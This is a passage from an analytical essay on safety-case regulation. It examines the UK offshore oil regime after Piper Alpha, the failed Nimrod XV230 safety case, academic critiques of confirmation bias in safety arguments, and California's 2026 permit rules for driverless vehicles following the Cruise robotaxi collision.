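Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 to 1.19 a year. Three platforms from the 1970s, including this one, accounted for 82% of the reduction. Expected deaths on the other ten fell by a little over half.

HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a comparison of the figures before and after the planned work. That is true of an error that affects both figures equally, such as a poor estimate of how often ships collide with platforms. But if operators were too optimistic about what the work would achieve, that error would remain in the comparison.

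Operators had a reason to make optimistic risk estimates. Seven of the 13 installations started with an individual risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, the boundary of unacceptable risk for workers. After the planned work, six of the seven were calculated to fall below it. Operators may have fixed their worst platforms, as the law intended, but an operator that needs to meet a known limit may also choose assumptions that lower its estimate.

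The starting figures also look high. The 13 installations accounted for about 8% of the offshore workforce, so the same average risk across the industry would mean about 50 deaths a year, or a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Either these installations were unusually dangerous, or their operators overestimated the original risk and so exaggerated the improvement.

### Costs and opinions

For HSE's evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University estimated the cost of the regime by asking companies what they had spent and scaling up the answers to the whole industry. Safety cases and the work they prompted cost £1.19 billion to £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast range of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. All the reforms after Piper Alpha together cost £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. Many companies said it was hard to separate safety case spending from other safety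 spending.

HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006. It expected most of this to come from fewer ordinary accidents and only £1.1 billion from a lower risk of catastrophe. In 1995, the financial benefits companies could quantify were still small.

The researchers also interviewed managers, most of whom supported the regime. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Nobody can fully separate the two influences, because the regulations carried out Cullen's recommendations and companies had started acting on his report before the regulations existed.

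Companies also used safety cases where no regulator required them. Fifteen of the 16 oil companies said the British regulations had improved their operations overseas, and three large companies were applying a safety case approach worldwide. These companies probably saw safety cases as more than paperwork. But some managers thought the approach helped them win business in other markets, so safety may not have been their only motive.

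Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter mistakenly thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to improve safety, and more than a fifth mistakenly thought HSE wrote them. Some of their confidence therefore rested on a belief that the regulator was doing work the law assigned to their employer.

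### Leaks between 1995 and 2011

A better test is whether dangerous events became less common. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied hydrocarbon releases, leaks of oil or gas that can catch fire or explode. The Piper Alpha disaster began with one. HSE's database recorded 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012, 192 of them major.

The researchers combined three databases to find out how many installations were operating each year. They then grouped the installations by type, location, water depth and age, and counted the releases in each group from 1995 to 2011. They left out spills of substances such as diesel and lubricants, which do not come from the production process. Their basic model was:

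ln(expected releases) = ln(number of installations) + b × year + effects of type, location, depth and age

The number *b* measures the trend, and it is negative if safety improves after allowing for the number and mix of installations. The researchers used two standard methods for analysing counts, Poisson regression, which assumes that counts vary only as much as chance would suggest, and negative binomial regression, which allows for the greater variation found in these data. They also ran both with the oil price added, because companies may cut spending on safety when prices are low.

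| Model | Estimated change in releases each year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | −3.2% | Yes |
| Poisson with oil price | −0.8% | No |
| Negative binomial | −3.6% | Yes |
| Negative binomial with oil price | −5.1% | No |

A fall of 3.2% a year compounds to about 40% between 1995 and 2011. The paper reports a total fall of 21%, apparently because it treats a fall of 0.21 releases a year in the average group as a percentage.

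Acheampong and colleagues attribute the decline to the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case regime, but their results do not establish this. When the model includes the oil price, the trend is no longer distinguishable from chance. The study also has no data from before the regime and no comparison group of platforms without safety cases, so its results only describe what happened while the regime was in force.

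Much else changed in those years. New regulations on fire, explosion, emergency response, management and design came into force in 1995 and 1996. The industry launched its own safety campaign in 1997, and newer installations had better technology. The researchers could not obtain figures for what companies spent on maintenance, and they did not know how HSE chose which platforms to inspect.

The timing also fits poorly with the view that acceptance itself made platforms safer. In a version of the model that estimates each year separately, the release rate stayed within 8% of its 1995 level until 2004. It then fell, and from 2008 to 2010 it was about 40% below the 1995 level. Every existing installation had an accepted case by the end of 1995, so an immediate effect should have appeared much earlier. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, an anomaly that the paper does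 not explain.

Promised improvements may have taken years to complete, which would explain some of the delay. The average number of major releases, the most serious leaks, did fall from 19 a year in 1997–98 to 3.6 in 2011–12. This is the most encouraging figure in the paper because these leaks are the most likely to cause another disaster, but it doesn't account for changes in the number or mix of installations.

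Inspection may have contributed to the later fall in releases. Between 2000 and 2004, HSE inspected platforms specifically to reduce them. Its inspectors were worried by what they saw, and HSE then examined the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on about 100 installations.

The results, published in 2007, exposed a serious weakness in the regime. Paterson reports that maintenance quality varied widely, even between platforms run by the same company. Some operators struggled to keep track of equipment that was defective or overdue for maintenance. The main structures and main barriers against leaks were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. HSE found that senior managers did not adequately understand the risk of operating with degraded safety equipment.

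All these platforms needed accepted safety cases, which operators were supposed to keep up to date as "living documents". The cases had evidently not prevented the decline, which HSE discovered by inspecting the equipment.

### The 2020 review

In its 2020 review of the 2015 regulations, HSE recommended keeping them. Burger (2019) compiled the evidence in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, mainly from surveys, workshops and interviews. The main question was whether safety cases were the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore.

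| Group | Agreed | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and others in the industry | 20 | 21 |
| Workers' safety representatives | 12 | 14 |
| HSE inspectors | 13 | 14 |

The only person who disagreed said that a company's whole safety management system controlled the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read".

HSE concluded that the regime was "fit for purpose". The survey shows that people with direct experience of the system wanted to keep it, including representatives of the workers, who have the most to lose from an accident. But the samples were small, and many respondents either worked for regulated companies or enforced the regulations. The review was supposed to establish whether risks had fallen, but it relied on opinion for this and did not analyse accidents or leaks.

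Respondents were more critical of the details. They thought the 2015 changes had maintained safety without improving it, although many welcomed the addition of environmental risks. They also said safety cases were becoming longer and more repetitive. According to the review, the size and complexity of safety cases made them less effective and of little use to the workforce. Managers had also complained about paperwork in 1995, and the 2005 reform was meant to reduce it.

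More recently, the regime appeared to have stopped producing gains. *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* (2025), in the trade magazine HSM, reports that HSE inspected 13 production operators between 2022 and 2024 after noticing that the industry's safety record was stagnating. It reports that the inspections led to major improvements.

### Should the United States copy Britain?

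In April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled. The United States regulated offshore safety with prescriptive rules. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also promoted energy development and collected the government's revenue from it, a conflict of interest much like the one in Britain before Piper Alpha. The US government then divided these functions among three bodies, and some observers urged it to adopt safety cases as well.

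British officials were confident in their own system. An independent review led by engineering professor Geoffrey Maitland found that the British regime already had important features that the American one had lacked. A parliamentary committee also considered the British approach superior. Safety cases exist largely to make companies plan for unlikely catastrophes, but the committee worried that the industry was still reacting to disasters instead.

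Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed the idea in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). One of her arguments, as Paterson summarises it, is that BP's experience with safety cases in the North Sea contributed to the attitude to risk that led to the disaster in the Gulf. A company that writes its own safety argument and has it accepted might well become overconfident. But Deepwater Horizon operated under prescriptive rules, so the accident is at least as much a reason to doubt those.

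Paterson accepts that the maintenance failures of 2007 were deeply troubling and could have led to a serious accident. He blames the way companies and the regulator applied the safety case approach, not the approach itself, and asks what critics would put in its place. In his view, detailed rules could not keep pace with the industry's technology. British officials took eight years to write one set of detailed rules in the 1970s, and offshore technology has since become far more complex.

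Regulating under a safety case regime is harder than Paterson suggests. To find a hazard that a company's own engineers have missed, the regulator needs people who understand the platform about as well as those engineers do. Paterson considers the job easier because the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for a whole industry and can concentrate on what companies are failing to see, especially when they are under pressure to cut costs.

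Britain's first round of safety cases suggests that a regulator needs many specialists to assess them. HSE's offshore division made assessment its top priority and still needed the whole transitional period to deal with 225 installations, many of which it accepted with work outstanding. A US regulator without enough specialists would have to delay production or accept arguments it had barely examined.

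Secrecy is another obstacle, because it prevents outsiders from making up for a regulator's shortage of expertise. HSE's evaluation did not name the 13 installations behind its estimate of risk, so readers could not compare the predictions with what later happened on each platform. Acheampong and colleagues had to leave out maintenance spending because companies kept it confidential. Outsiders can at least read the rules that a platform has to meet under a prescriptive regime, whereas much of the standard in a safety case regime is in the operator's own document.

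British practice partly answers this objection. Operators must give workers' safety representatives a summary of the safety case. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), the partnership through which HSE now regulates the industry, also publishes details of individual leaks. Its *Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1* (2026) lists each release with the operator's name, the installation and the severity. The list shows, for example, that CNOOC's Scott platform had a minor gas leak on 13 March 2026, but not whether the platform's safety case had treated such a leak as likely, or whether the operator has changed the case since.

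Paterson advised the United States to borrow selected ideas rather than copy the whole system. The British experience suggests that regulators would need enough inspectors to check the equipment after a safety case is accepted, since inspections uncovered the decay of 2007.

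## The Nimrod aircraft and the failure of an accepted safety case

Offshore inspectors found decaying equipment on platforms whose safety cases the regulator had accepted. The Royal Air Force (RAF) learned of a similar mismatch between a safety case and the actual aircraft only after a Nimrod caught fire in the air, killing all 14 people on board.

### The fire

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod MR2 reconnaissance aircraft with the serial number XV230 took on fuel from a tanker during a mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

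This account comes from *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who later became a judge, to examine the wider causes of the accident. Haddon-Cave spent two years doing so and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

An RAF Board of Inquiry had already concluded that fuel probably collected in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment of the lower fuselage, and ignited on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave agreed. His Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source of the fuel and a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

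The aircraft's manufacturers had created the hazard in three steps over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried the hot air, in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an additional air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

If the fuel did overflow, probably nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that the valve that released the excess fuel and the hot duct were both working as designed. An engineer who checked each part against its specification would have found no fault. Finding the danger required asking where the fuel would go after it left the valve.

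### Who wrote the case and who accepted it

From September 2002, Ministry of Defence (MOD) regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. Three organisations were responsible for the Nimrod's:

- BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the work.
- The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed support for the fleet, accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase.
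- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and it also signed off BAE's work.

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". For many of these hazards, it had only vaguely recommended further work. In his summary, Haddon-Cave accuses BAE of deliberately concealing how much was unfinished and giving its customer the impression that the job was complete.

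The customer could have found this out by reading the reports, but Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team had not read them carefully and had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the key handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalls that the approval took place during a PowerPoint session.

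The day after the Review came out, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly" (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

The safety case listed the risk of a fire from the cross-feed duct as Hazard H73, but BAE had not properly assessed it and left it open and unclassified. When the project team dealt with the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "tolerable". The people who prepared the case had therefore recorded the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft but misjudged how serious it was. They seem to have missed one route to the fire entirely. Earlier flights had shown that fuel from the overflow valve could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints, but the safety case did not identify the risk of having the valve just in front of the bay.

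### Errors of fact

The project team's rating also rested on a false description of the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the safety case.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
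| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside | Some ducts had no insulation, and on others it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had a leak about once a fortnight |

The leak estimate should have looked wrong to anyone who compared it with maintenance records. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the estimate covered all the couplings on an aircraft, 26 leaks would take 26 million flying hours, equivalent to nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying nonstop for a year.

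Errors like these multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety case put the chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000,000 per flying hour, of the duct being hot at the time at 1 in 20, and of the suppression system failing at 1 in 10, but the true chance of a leak was 1 in 10,000.

- On paper: 1/1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 200 million flying hours
- In the air: 1/10,000 × 1 × 1 = 1 in 10,000 flying hours

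Both figures overstate the chance of a fire because not every leak would reach the duct, but the second is still 20,000 times the first. The optimistic leak rate accounts for a factor of 100. The other factor of 200 comes from relying on a suppression system that did not exist and assuming the duct was cold.

Maintenance staff at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, could have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. Haddon-Cave found that they had played no part in preparing the safety case and that very few knew it existed. The full version could be opened only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

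### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the whole project was undermined by the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as a way of documenting something they thought they already knew. This assumption also helps to explain why nobody read the reports. Someone who is sure that the aircraft is safe will see a hazard marked "open" as unfinished paperwork rather than a cause for alarm.

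The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had carried the hot duct, the air-conditioning unit and the permanent refuelling equipment together only since about 1989, so the record for that combination covered about 12 years when work on the safety case began. The RAF had also started to use its Nimrods more intensively in the late 1990s, in Kosovo and then in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the MOD kept postponing their retirement. Most of the record came from years when the aircraft were younger and their work was less demanding.

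The record also contained warnings. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks from the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to accept as normal. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, the air-conditioning duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. In Haddon-Cave's view, the rupture should have been a "wake-up call".

Cost cuts and reorganisation distracted the people who might have noticed the flaws in the safety case. After a 1998 defence review, the MOD organisation that supported the fleet had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

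Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. This is persuasive for H73, since the hazard was already on the list and the facts needed to assess it were available at Kinloss. But a competent team in 2004 would have had to pick it out from many hazards without his hindsight, and then persuade the MOD to pay for changes to an old aircraft awaiting replacement.

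### A military approval

The Nimrod safety case was part of the military airworthiness system and was never the basis of a civil licence. The MOD owned the aircraft, flew them through the RAF, set the airworthiness rules and accepted the safety case. No outside regulator comparable to ONR or the offshore regulator had to give permission. The fleet had also been in service since 1969, so rejecting the case would have meant deciding whether to ground aircraft the armed forces were using in a war.

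In civil aviation, according to the Military Aviation Authority, manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airlines each argue that their own part of the work is safe, and nobody has to write a single case for the whole. This works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do a wider range of more dangerous jobs, so the military regulator wants one argument that covers the aircraft, its crew and its use.

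The accident therefore cannot show how a civil regulator would have treated the same document, but it does show that an operator, a contractor and a paid adviser can all approve a safety case that none of them has checked. The internal reviews that ONR relies on when it does not examine a case itself could fail in the same way.

Haddon-Cave wanted an independent authority to take over military airworthiness, and the MOD created the Military Aviation Authority, which still gets its powers from the defence secretary. He made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them.

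### Setting out to prove safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem extends beyond one badly managed project. She has argued since 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

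*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) argues that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will notice and collect facts that support that conclusion, so certification should ask them to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The dry bay illustrates the difference. An engineer who has to show that the bay is safe from fire might find a reference to a suppression system, enter it as evidence and move on to the next hazard. If the task were to work out how a fire could start there, the engineer would have to look for fuel and a hot surface. That would mean checking every pipe and valve that could supply the fuel, including the overflow valve just in front of the bay, and asking when the duct was hot.

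In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. She adds that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss of the Nimrod. This is only partly fair to Haddon-Cave. He said that military safety cases had become dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security, but he blamed the accident on a bad safety case and believed that a good one would have prevented it. Leveson doubts that the people who have to write safety cases will reliably produce good ones.

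The same bias might affect the regulator. An assessor who starts from the applicant's argument may adopt the applicant's view of which hazards matter. The safety researcher Andrew Rae raised this point of Leveson's on a mailing list of specialists. Ladkin (2014) replied in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asking why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace did not suffer badly from the same bias. Another post to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and reported no sign of systematic bias among safety case assessors.

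These are experienced people's impressions, and people find it hard to see their own bias. If companies do submit the same evidence everywhere, other forms of certification may be just as prone to bias. That would weaken Leveson's case against safety cases in particular, but it would not make them any more reliable. The second writer also gave an example of a bias that regulation does create. An international standard allows engineers to reuse old software if it is "proven in use", and the writer considered the standard's requirements weak. The Nimrod safety case made much the same argument about a whole aircraft.

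*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. If so, the people who write a safety case cannot remove the bias by being careful, and someone else has to look for what they missed.

### Checks that could not have found the danger

An honest and unbiased reviewer can also give false assurance if the review could never have revealed a problem. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give unwarranted assurance.

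QinetiQ's approval is a clear example. A few invented numbers show why it was worthless. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a safety case is sound. An adviser who reads it carefully would approve 90% of sound cases and 30% of unsound ones. If that adviser approves the case, the outsider can be more confident:

0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%

An adviser who signs without reading would approve every case, sound or not, so the outsider should still put the chance at 80% after seeing the signature. The record of the approval looks the same whether or not the adviser read the case. A list of completed reviews is therefore weak evidence of safety unless readers also know what the reviewers examined and how often they object.

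The railways had a similar problem. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard evidence of it when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Other witnesses criticised the use of outside consultants to write the cases. Haddon-Cave repeats this evidence to show that his criticisms of military safety cases were not new. He adds that consultants sometimes justified their invoices by making documents longer, which gave the documents what people in the trade called a "thud factor".

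### Faulty reasoning in real safety cases

The argument connecting a safety case's facts to its claim can be wrong even when the facts are right. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, examines three industrial safety cases and finds that logical fallacies were common enough to matter and followed recurring patterns. It classifies these patterns to help writers and reviewers find and remove errors. Three cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are across industry, but they suggest that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were not unusually bad at reasoning.

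Regulators' experience supports this. ONR gives the example of authors who assume, early in a nuclear safety case, that two safety systems are far enough apart that a fire would not destroy both. In later chapters they treat the assumption as fact, although nobody has checked it. ONR has also noticed that when authors rely on expert judgement, the experts usually find that no further work or spending is necessary. If expert judgement were a real test, experts would sometimes find that more was needed. ONR tells its inspectors to read the Nimrod Review and to ask nuclear operators how they have applied its lessons.

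*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters from real safety cases. The taxonomy may help as a checklist for a reviewer who does not know where to start. It is less useful for catching a mistake like the one about the cold duct, where the reasoning was valid and the reviewer needed to know how crews used the aircraft.

### Keeping the instrument

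Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech, and in the Review he recommended that the MOD keep them but rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Pilots and maintenance staff would have a major role in preparing them, and industry would no longer write them.

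John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York made a related suggestion, which Haddon-Cave adopted, that the top claim should be that the risks are under control and that the case should point out where more work is necessary. After reviewing practice in six British industries, Sujan and colleagues (2016) similarly thought that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to demonstrate acceptable safety to regulators.

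That may be good advice for hospitals, but a licensing authority must still use even an honest list of risks to decide whether a system may operate, and the applicant still wants approval. Haddon-Cave's plan also raised a question about independence. He recommended that the regulator own each aircraft's risk case. That would keep contractors from controlling the argument, but the regulator would then be judging a document for which it was responsible.

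The MOD did not adopt the new name. The Military Aviation Authority still requires an "air system safety case", defined as an argument that the aircraft is safe for a given use, and it places the burden on the operator. Its manual repeats Haddon-Cave's criticisms at length as a warning. The Authority also admits in the manual that many later safety cases were collections of evidence with no clear connection to a claim, and that audits had found the subject poorly understood. The accident and the better rules had evidently not stopped people from writing the kind of case Haddon-Cave had criticised.

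Kelly's answer to the charge of bias is that a safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it. He thought that organisations often overlooked the second. He also warned against writing the case after the design is final, when changes are too expensive and people can only make excuses for the problems they find. Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher in London, and the computer scientist John Rushby have gone further with a method called Assurance 2.0. It makes the search for defeaters and counter-evidence an explicit part of preparing a case, and its users must record how they resolved each doubt.

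This meets much of Leveson's objection, because somebody now has the task of looking for danger. But the Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser who was supposed to challenge it, and hundreds of its pages described hazards as open. The project team closed the most important of these hazards by calling the risk tolerable. A search for counter-evidence protects people only if whoever carries it out can leave a doubt open without losing a contract or a promotion.

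### Research on whether safety cases work

Neither the offshore leak data nor research on other industries has settled whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write that supporters claim many benefits and critics raise plausible objections. They dismiss some of the objections, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost. A government that rejected safety cases for lack of evidence would have trouble justifying the alternatives.

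The broadest attempt to collect the evidence is a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. They surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They sorted the claimed benefits into seven groups and, for each, set out the evidence for and against it and the mechanism that was supposed to produce it. The review is a useful guide to why people believe in safety cases, but its sources mostly record the judgement of people who work with them and cannot measure how many accidents safety cases prevent.

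*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) has the same limitation because it also studies experts' opinions. It lists other published criticisms, including the lack of guidance on writing an effective argument and the difficulty of expressing how confident a reader should be in the conclusion.

Some researchers have proposed calculating how far to trust a safety case's top claim by assigning a number to each piece of evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had rarely tested their methods in controlled experiments or on past cases, and usually offered one example in which the calculation gave a sensible answer.

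One example is a poor test of a formula, because a bad formula can sometimes give sensible answers. Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, any of which could destroy an aircraft. The assessors are 99% confident that nine are under control but only 10% confident about the tenth. Averaging these figures gives about 90% confidence in the whole case. The correct figure cannot be above 10%, because the aircraft is safe only if all ten hazards are under control. Averaging would look reasonable if the assessors were about equally confident that each hazard was under control.

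Testing experimentally whether safety cases reduce accidents would take too long to be practical. Suppose that aircraft without safety cases have one fatal accident in every 100,000 flying hours, and that safety cases halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need 4.5 million flying hours in each group, with about 68 accidents in total. A fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would take 450 years to fly enough hours for one group. Regulators are also unlikely to choose dangerous systems at random to operate without safety cases, and companies that adopt safety cases voluntarily probably differ from others in ways that affect safety.

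Researchers could more easily test how well people review safety cases. They could plant known errors in an argument, give it to groups of assessors with different instructions and count the errors each group finds. If Leveson is right, assessors told to show that the system is unsafe should find more errors than assessors told to check that the case is adequate. The experiment would take weeks instead of centuries and would test the step at which the Nimrod's reviewers failed, though it would not measure accidents.

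## California's permits for driverless vehicles

The people who approved the Nimrod's safety case could have checked it by asking the RAF's own maintenance staff, but a civil regulator often has to rely on what the operator tells it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, faced this problem in October 2023, after a collision involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

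### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging began, according to a briefing for state legislators, the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

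The DMV had already had trouble with Cruise that August. Days after the California Public Utilities Commission let the company run a commercial service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. Under rules dating from 2018, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. British ministers had faced the same limited choice with the early offshore oil licences.

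The 2018 rules did not require a safety case, so it is impossible to tell from this episode whether one would have prevented the injury. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but a good safety case would have covered the situations in which it is dangerous, including when someone may be under the car. Even with a safety case, the DMV would have needed the full recording, which Cruise had, to learn what happened on 2 October.

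The rules California adopted in 2026 include measures to make operators more candid. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV may suspend a permit immediately if the operator (the "manufacturer" in the rules) has misrepresented safety information. Whoever prepares a plan or report for an application must sign it under penalty of perjury. Vehicles must carry a recorder that stores sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum does not cover the seconds after a collision, when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian.

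The DMV can also demand information about an incident. It first proposed giving operators 72 hours to answer a preliminary notice and ten days to answer a fuller request. After operators objected, it asked only for a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It can still shorten the time for a severe incident.

Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. They give the notice to the operator, which must forward it to the DMV. The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. If an operator failed to forward a notice, the DMV might never learn of the violation.

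### Three permits

The California DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To run a driverless service, an operator needs three permits in turn: the first for testing with a safety driver, the second for testing without one, and the third for deployment, which covers commercial service. Unlike the old rules, the new ones set minimum mileages for moving from one permit to the next, counted in miles that the vehicles drove themselves on public roads.

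| Vehicle | Before driverless testing | Before driverless deployment | Before expanding a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (up to 10,000 pounds) | 50,000 with a safety driver | 50,000 without one | 25,000 |
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 with a safety driver | 10,000 without one | 10,000 |
| Heavy (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver and 500,000 without one | 250,000 |

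The miles must come from the whole operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. Heavy trucks, which the old rules banned, may drive up to four-fifths of these miles in other states if conditions there are comparable.

Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits do not expire. California also does not require periodic reviews of a deployed fleet's safety case, whereas Britain requires them for offshore platforms and nuclear sites. Robotaxi companies must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

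### What the operator must submit

An application for any of the three permits must include a "comprehensive description" of a safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to show that safety engineering has kept the driving system from posing an unreasonable risk. The description must cover evidence in five areas. The examples in this table are invented.

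| Area | Source of danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Equipment or software that fails | A brake controller stops responding |
| Safety of the intended function | A system that works as designed but cannot handle the situation | Low sun dazzles a working camera |
| AI safety | Weaknesses specific to machine learning | The software saw few wheelchair users in training and misjudges how they move |
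| Cybersecurity | Attackers | An intruder sends false steering commands |
| Operational safety | The way people run the fleet | A mechanic returns a car to service with a loose sensor |

The second area would have covered the Nimrod's overflow valve, and it would also cover a car that correctly pulls over while a person is underneath it.

The description must also address each of 14 elements of "core safety information" or explain why it does not apply. The elements include the vehicle's use, its design, testing, the safety management system, maintenance, cybersecurity and the operator's response to incidents. Four apply only to driverless testing and deployment: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with emergency crews, and misuse by passengers.

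The rules are stricter about the operator's organisation than about testing and design, although the main question for the public is whether the vehicle drives safely. An operator that uses remote staff "shall" report the average and maximum delay on the link to the vehicle and how it tested that the vehicle can cope with that delay. It "shall" also give examples of safety incidents that its management system detected. But the description of testing only "may" include how the tests cover known and unknown dangerous situations, and the description of the design has to cover only non-proprietary aspects.

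The element titled "Post Crash Vehicle Response" has a similar gap. The operator must explain how it will communicate, help the people involved and collect data after a crash, but despite the title, it does not have to say how the car should move after an impact. The list of elements is not exhaustive, so the DMV could ask for this, and the Cruise crash gives it good reason to.

### How the demand changed in drafting

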